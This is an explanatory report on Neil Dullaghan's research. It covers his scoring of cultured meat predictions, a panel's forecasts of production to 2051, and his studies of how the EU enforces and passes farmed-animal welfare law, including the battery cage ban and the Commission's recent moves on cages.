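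Jain's other result is more informative. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. About 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue, as one would expect if many of their answers about extinction were pseudo-opinions.

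Concern is widespread by another measure. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. This is compatible with the low levels of daily worry in Pulse, since a person can be more concerned than excited and still seldom worry.

### Dullaghan's documented contact with AI

Dullaghan has no known public statement on AI risk or AI policy. His clearest link to the subject is Jamie Harris's essay *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025), in which Harris thanked him and ten other people for feedback on the draft. Harris argued that AI able to transform the economy and society could arrive by 2030, and that animal advocates should change their plans accordingly, for example by looking for quicker results or trying to make AI systems care about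 animals. Being thanked does not mean that Dullaghan agreed with Harris.

Dullaghan's work at the Animal Welfare Fund has also touched on AI tools. Sarek, Dullaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Welfare Fund*, listed a $60,000 grant to Open Paws, which develops open-source AI tools for animal advocates, but did not identify the manager who handled it. The grant was one of 11 that the fund paid out in the second half of 2025. The three-year strategy that the fund published in November 2025 does not include AI among its priorities. Dullaghan's August 2026 post for the EA Animal Welfare Fund (2026) urged animal charities to plan for much larger budgets and did not discuss AI.

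## Forecasts of cultured meat and research on European animal law

Donors who want fewer animals in factory farms can help develop meat substitutes or fund campaigns to change the law. Dullaghan studied both at Rethink Priorities. He looked at cultured meat, a substitute that companies grow from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. If it were about to replace ordinary meat, donors would have less reason to fund campaigns for laws that take a decade or more to affect farms.

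### Scoring old predictions

In *Cultured Meat Predictions Were Overly Optimistic* (2021), Dullaghan collected 273 public predictions, mostly from cultured meat companies. He took 186 from a *Mother Jones* article and 11 from Animal Charity Evaluators, and found the other 76 in his own research. Of the 84 predictions whose outcomes were already known, nine were right and 75 were wrong.

Most of the 84 predictions were about when cultured meat would go on sale. It was first sold on 19 December 2020, when a private club in Singapore served chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat. Two dishes cost about $17, and the manufacturer, Eat Just, lost money on them. Dullaghan's team later sent volunteers to buy some, but they were unable to.

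Only four of the nine correct predictions were clear successes. Of the other five, three gave only a minimum wait for a product, of two, three or five years. Another was for a "commercially viable" product, but the nuggets were sold at a loss. Eat Just made the fifth in the month of its own launch. Every wrong prediction about sales was too early, and no prediction for more than seven years ahead was correct.

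Dullaghan later raised the number of wrong predictions about sales from 52 to 56 but did not update the total of 75 wrong predictions, so the true score was probably 9 right and 79 wrong. In January 2022 he added the predictions that had expired at the end of 2021. Of the 90 predictions about sales, 10 were right and 80 wrong.

This is good evidence that the people who made public predictions were too optimistic, but it does not mean that each open prediction has a one-in-nine chance of coming true. The scores are not independent, because many depended on the same event. If Eat Just had launched two years earlier, many of the wrong predictions might have been right. Most of the 113 open predictions about sales named a particular company or a meat other than chicken, so the launch of chicken nuggets in Singapore could not resolve them. Optimists also tend to set earlier deadlines, and predictions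 that cultured meat would arrive in 2040 cannot be scored yet. Dullaghan warned that his sample was not systematic, that many predictions were vague and that few gave a probability.

Readers raised other doubts. Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher, suspected that pessimists seldom publish predictions, and thought the forecasters might have been wrong about the speed of progress but not about the outcome. Another reader blamed the pandemic for some of the delays. The reply was that the pandemic may have delayed some launches but could not explain why Eat Just missed one planned for 2019. Several people wanted a comparison with other industries, but nobody supplied one. The review gives donors a reason to discount cultured meat companies' promises, but without that comparison it cannot show whether these companies forecast worse than other start-ups.

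### Forecasts of production to 2051

In late 2021, Dullaghan and his colleague Linch Zhang paid five highly ranked forecasters from the prediction website Metaculus and one cultured meat scientist to answer 29 forecasting questions. Rethink Priorities published the results in 2022 as *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*. Dullaghan and Zhang asked how much cultured meat companies would sell. Most earlier forecasts had been about price, but a company with enough investors can sell a little meat at any price. They counted only products in which cultured cells made up more than 51% of the meat, and asked the panel to assume that no transformative AI would arrive first.

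| Tonnes sold within 12 months | Chance by end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

The panel thought that cultured meat would more likely than not fail to reach the lowest threshold, 100,000 tonnes, by the end of 2051. American makers of plant-based meat produced roughly that much in 2020, while the world produces about 545 million tonnes of meat and seafood a year. Dullaghan and Zhang concluded that a small push now would not make cultured meat widely available soon, and that donors should consider long-term support or alternatives.

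The forecasters disagreed about whether a factory can produce meat more cheaply than an animal can. Optimists pointed to solar panels and genome sequencing, which became far cheaper than most people expected. Pessimists replied that a chicken is already an efficient bioreactor with its own immune system, and that a factory must replicate those functions at a lower cost. The forecasters also disagreed about how much to trust a 2020 study by David Humbird, which found that cultured meat would be very hard to produce cheaply.

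The combined figures hide some of this disagreement. Two of the six forecasters gave more than 50 million tonnes a chance above 40%, yet the table shows 9%. Dullaghan and Zhang had converted each probability into odds, taken the geometric mean and converted the result back. Suppose two people say 45% and four say 3%. Their odds are 0.818 and 0.031, and the geometric mean is

(0.818² × 0.031⁴)^(1/6) = 0.092,

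which is a probability of about 8%. A simple average gives 17%. The method is reasonable, because someone who says 3% and not 10% is making a strong claim, but a reader who sees only the final number will miss the split.

### Criticism and later events

David Manheim, an economist and forecaster, made this point in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"* (2025). The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published it with a second review in *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*. Manheim thought the exercise was well designed but small, and regretted that the forecasters could not discuss their answers. He also found that one price estimate in the reference material was 1,000 times too high. The estimate was for a growth factor, a protein that makes cells multiply. One of the two authors replied that the error looked like a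 typo and might have influenced the results a little.

He objected mainly to the focus on cheap, mass-market meat. He argued that a cultured meat company could start with foie gras and use the profits to expand, as Tesla sold sports cars before family cars. He also wrote, without giving figures, that the report had reduced donations to the field, so its pessimistic forecast might be partly self-fulfilling.

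The other reviewer, the biologist Estere Seinkmane, argued that the forecasts were out of date by August 2025. Companies claimed costs below $20 per kilogram, and total funding had passed $3 billion. She also thought the field already had more than 250 researchers, which the panel had given a 52% chance by 2036. But the panel's main forecasts were about sales. Dullaghan had said he would change his mind if somebody publicly demonstrated producing more than 1,000 tonnes within two years, and Manheim noted that nobody had done so after three. Like the panel, Manheim expected sales to stay below 100,000 tonnes until 2031, but he thought its 46% chance of sales reaching that level by 2051 was far too low.

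Events since then fit the near-term forecast. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) reviewed the industry for Rethink Priorities as of April 2026. Believer Meats had built a plant that could make 12,000 tonnes a year, but the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Nine such plants would have to run at full capacity to make more than 100,000 tonnes a year. Italy, Hungary and eight American states have banned the sale of cultured meat. Companies report much cheaper ingredients, but Moulange and McAuliffe caution that most of these figures come from the companies or their investors.

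### How the EU enforces animal welfare law

Dullaghan's main subject was European Union (EU) law. He explained in an introductory essay for Rethink Priorities that it is appealing because a single law can protect animals in 27 countries. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. National ministers in the Council and the elected European Parliament then amend it and vote on it. Many of the rules for farmed animals are directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law and enforce.

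In 2020, Rethink Priorities published Dullaghan's report *Do countries comply with EU animal welfare laws?* National inspectors visit farms, and governments can fine farmers who break the rules or cut their EU subsidies. The subsidy cut for the same offence could range from nothing to 20%, depending on the country. The European Commission audits the inspection services but cannot correct a breach on a farm. If a government fails to enforce a directive, the Commission can send warnings and then take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Most governments back down before a judgment. Those that do not can delay compliance for years, since the average case lasted 38 months and compliance after a judgment took another 28.

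Dullaghan drew on Commission audits, reports by the EU's financial auditors, a survey of chief veterinary officers, the farming press and investigations by animal groups. Much of the data came from governments that had an incentive to appear compliant, and he considered whether some had adjusted their figures to do so.

### The battery cage ban

His most detailed case was directive 1999/74/EC, which banned battery cages for hens. Farmers could not install new ones after 2003, and farms with more than 350 hens had to remove existing ones by 2012. They could still use "enriched" cages, which have perches, litter, a nesting box and a little more space.

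In 1996, battery cages held 93% of the EU's 271 million hens, or about 252 million. By 2008, when the EU had more members, battery cages still held about 258 million. One reason the number had not fallen was doubt about the deadline. The Commission had promised to confirm the details by January 2005 but did so only in January 2008, and many farmers did not want to pay for new housing if their competitors might get an extension. In 2010, Poland was still asking for a delay until 2017, and some countries allowed farmers to install new battery cages as late as 2011.

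The Commission refused to move the deadline, and governments stepped up inspections. When the ban took effect, between 46 and 84 million hens were still in illegal cages, and the Commission sent warnings to all 13 countries in breach. The Czech Republic and Bulgaria effectively blocked Polish eggs, and governments agreed informally to keep illegal eggs inside the country that produced them. According to official figures, 800,000 hens were in battery cages in 2013 and none in 2014.

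Those figures may be too favorable. According to the same report, about 20 million hens were still in battery cages in Italy and Greece when the Commission took both countries to court in 2013, and campaigners filmed illegal Greek cages in July 2014. The court ruled against both governments, but they paid only legal costs. But egg prices rose and flocks shrank around the deadline, which Dullaghan took as evidence that most of the change was real.

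He then estimated how many hens would have stayed in battery cages if nobody had enforced the law. Farmers culled about 33 million hens in 2011 and 2012, presumably earlier than they had planned. Another 26 to 64 million were in illegal cages outside Italy and Greece after the deadline, and enforcement may have shortened their time there. The low estimate counts only the 33 million culled hens, or 9% of the EU's 365 million. The high estimate adds the 64 million, for a total of 97 million, or 27%. Even the low estimate is uncertain, because it includes the whole cull, and Europe's debt crisis was also closing farms at the time.

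Compliance with rules about daily care is harder to check than the use of cages, and farmers have ignored some of these rules for decades. The EU has prohibited routine tail docking of pigs since 1994, but as many as 90% of pigs still lost part of their tails. Dullaghan answered the objection that pursuing the last offenders is a poor use of money if most farmers eventually comply. He argued that in these cases many farmers would have kept breaking the rules for years without outside pressure, and that widespread disobedience can become an argument for repeal. Charity Entrepreneurship later drew heavily on his report when it assessed ideas for new charities.

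### Advice on passing new laws

Two further reports, totalling more than 57,000 words, examined how such laws come about. *Strategic considerations for upcoming EU farmed animal legislation* (Dullaghan, 2021) summarised them. He studied seven directives on six issues: battery cages, sow stalls, veal crates, tethers, tail docking and the crowding of chickens raised for meat.

The Commission seldom proposes a law that it expects to fail. In the cases Dullaghan studied, it had usually acted once between just under a quarter and almost half of member countries, including two or three of the main producers, had stricter rules of their own or seemed to favour reform. Farmers in those countries then had a reason to want the same rules for their competitors. Timing also mattered, as most of the proposals came while a sympathetic country held the Council's six-month rotating chair.

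Britain, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands had long formed the bloc in favour of animal welfare, and resistance came mostly from southern and eastern Europe. France had helped weaken the 2007 law on chickens. Britain's exit from the EU removed the bloc's largest member, and Dullaghan saw Germany as the best replacement.

He advised campaigners to begin in the countries most open to reform, where national bans would give the Commission a reason to act. Once the Commission had proposed a law, he advised turning to countries that might join a blocking minority, such as Poland, Italy, Spain and Romania. Under the Council's usual rule, four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. For hens, he suggested pressing for bans by 2030 in Denmark, Italy, Sweden and Slovenia, and continuing to campaign against companies in countries such as Greece and Romania, where politicians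 were less likely to listen.

The evidence for this advice is weak. Dullaghan acknowledged that he had only a handful of cases and that all those he had studied in depth were successes, so he also used research on EU decisions in other fields. But campaigners need to know how often the same conditions led to failure, and they cannot learn that from successes alone.

Dullaghan returned to the subject in 2025 with an assessment of the changed political situation, which included forecasts of specific decisions and advice on where to spend money. Rethink Priorities shares it only with selected funders, campaign groups and partners because it considers the analysis sensitive. This secrecy makes sense if opponents might use the advice, but it also prevents outsiders from scoring the forecasts as Dullaghan scored those of the cultured meat companies. His book, *The Compassion Mandate: Remaking the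 European Union's Leadership on Farmed Animal Welfare*, discusses the subject more publicly. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy held a webinar with him about the book in January 2026 and posted the recording online.

### What the Commission has done since 2021

In 2021, Dullaghan expected the Commission to propose new welfare laws in late 2023, followed by one or two years of negotiation. This was reasonable, because nearly 1.4 million people had signed the End the Cage Age petition, and that June the Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. In late 2023, it proposed new rules on the transport of animals and on the welfare of dogs and cats, but nothing on cages.

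The petition's organisers sued in March 2024. On 25 November 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not setting a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). The ruling does not itself ban cages.

By then, the Commission had announced new plans in a livestock strategy published in July 2026. It planned proposals for hens and for chickens raised for meat by the end of the year, and for pigs by July 2027. It left out ducks and rabbits, although campaigners had highlighted rabbits, among other animals. The Commission also aims to end the routine killing of male chicks and is considering holding imports to EU standards, as reported in La Zona Veggie's *La Comisión Europea plantea el fin de las jaulas para algunas especies* (2026). As of early December 2026, it had apparently still not published the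 proposal on hens.

A leaked draft would give egg farmers 12 years to stop using cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). In Humane World for Animals' *12 years is too long*, campaigners welcomed the plan but objected to the wait. A 12-year period ending in 2040 would start in 2028, which fits a proposal in late 2026 and the one or two years of negotiation that Dullaghan expected.

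His timing on cages was therefore wrong by about three years, though he had taken the date from the Commission. He had recommended that Sweden, Spain and Belgium use their terms chairing the Council between 2023 and 2024 to promote cage-free farming. Denmark, another reliable ally, chaired it in late 2025. None of these terms produced a proposal on cages. He was more accurate about the length of the transition, since he had warned that reforms of animal housing usually allow at least ten years. He also hoped for new minimum standards by 2029, which is still possible.

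Nine years into the earlier ban's 13-year transition, farmers still kept about as many hens in battery cages as before it began. If they wait as long this time, most caged hens will see little change until the late 2030s, unless the new law stops farmers from installing new cages early in the transition and the Commission makes clear that it will not extend the deadline.
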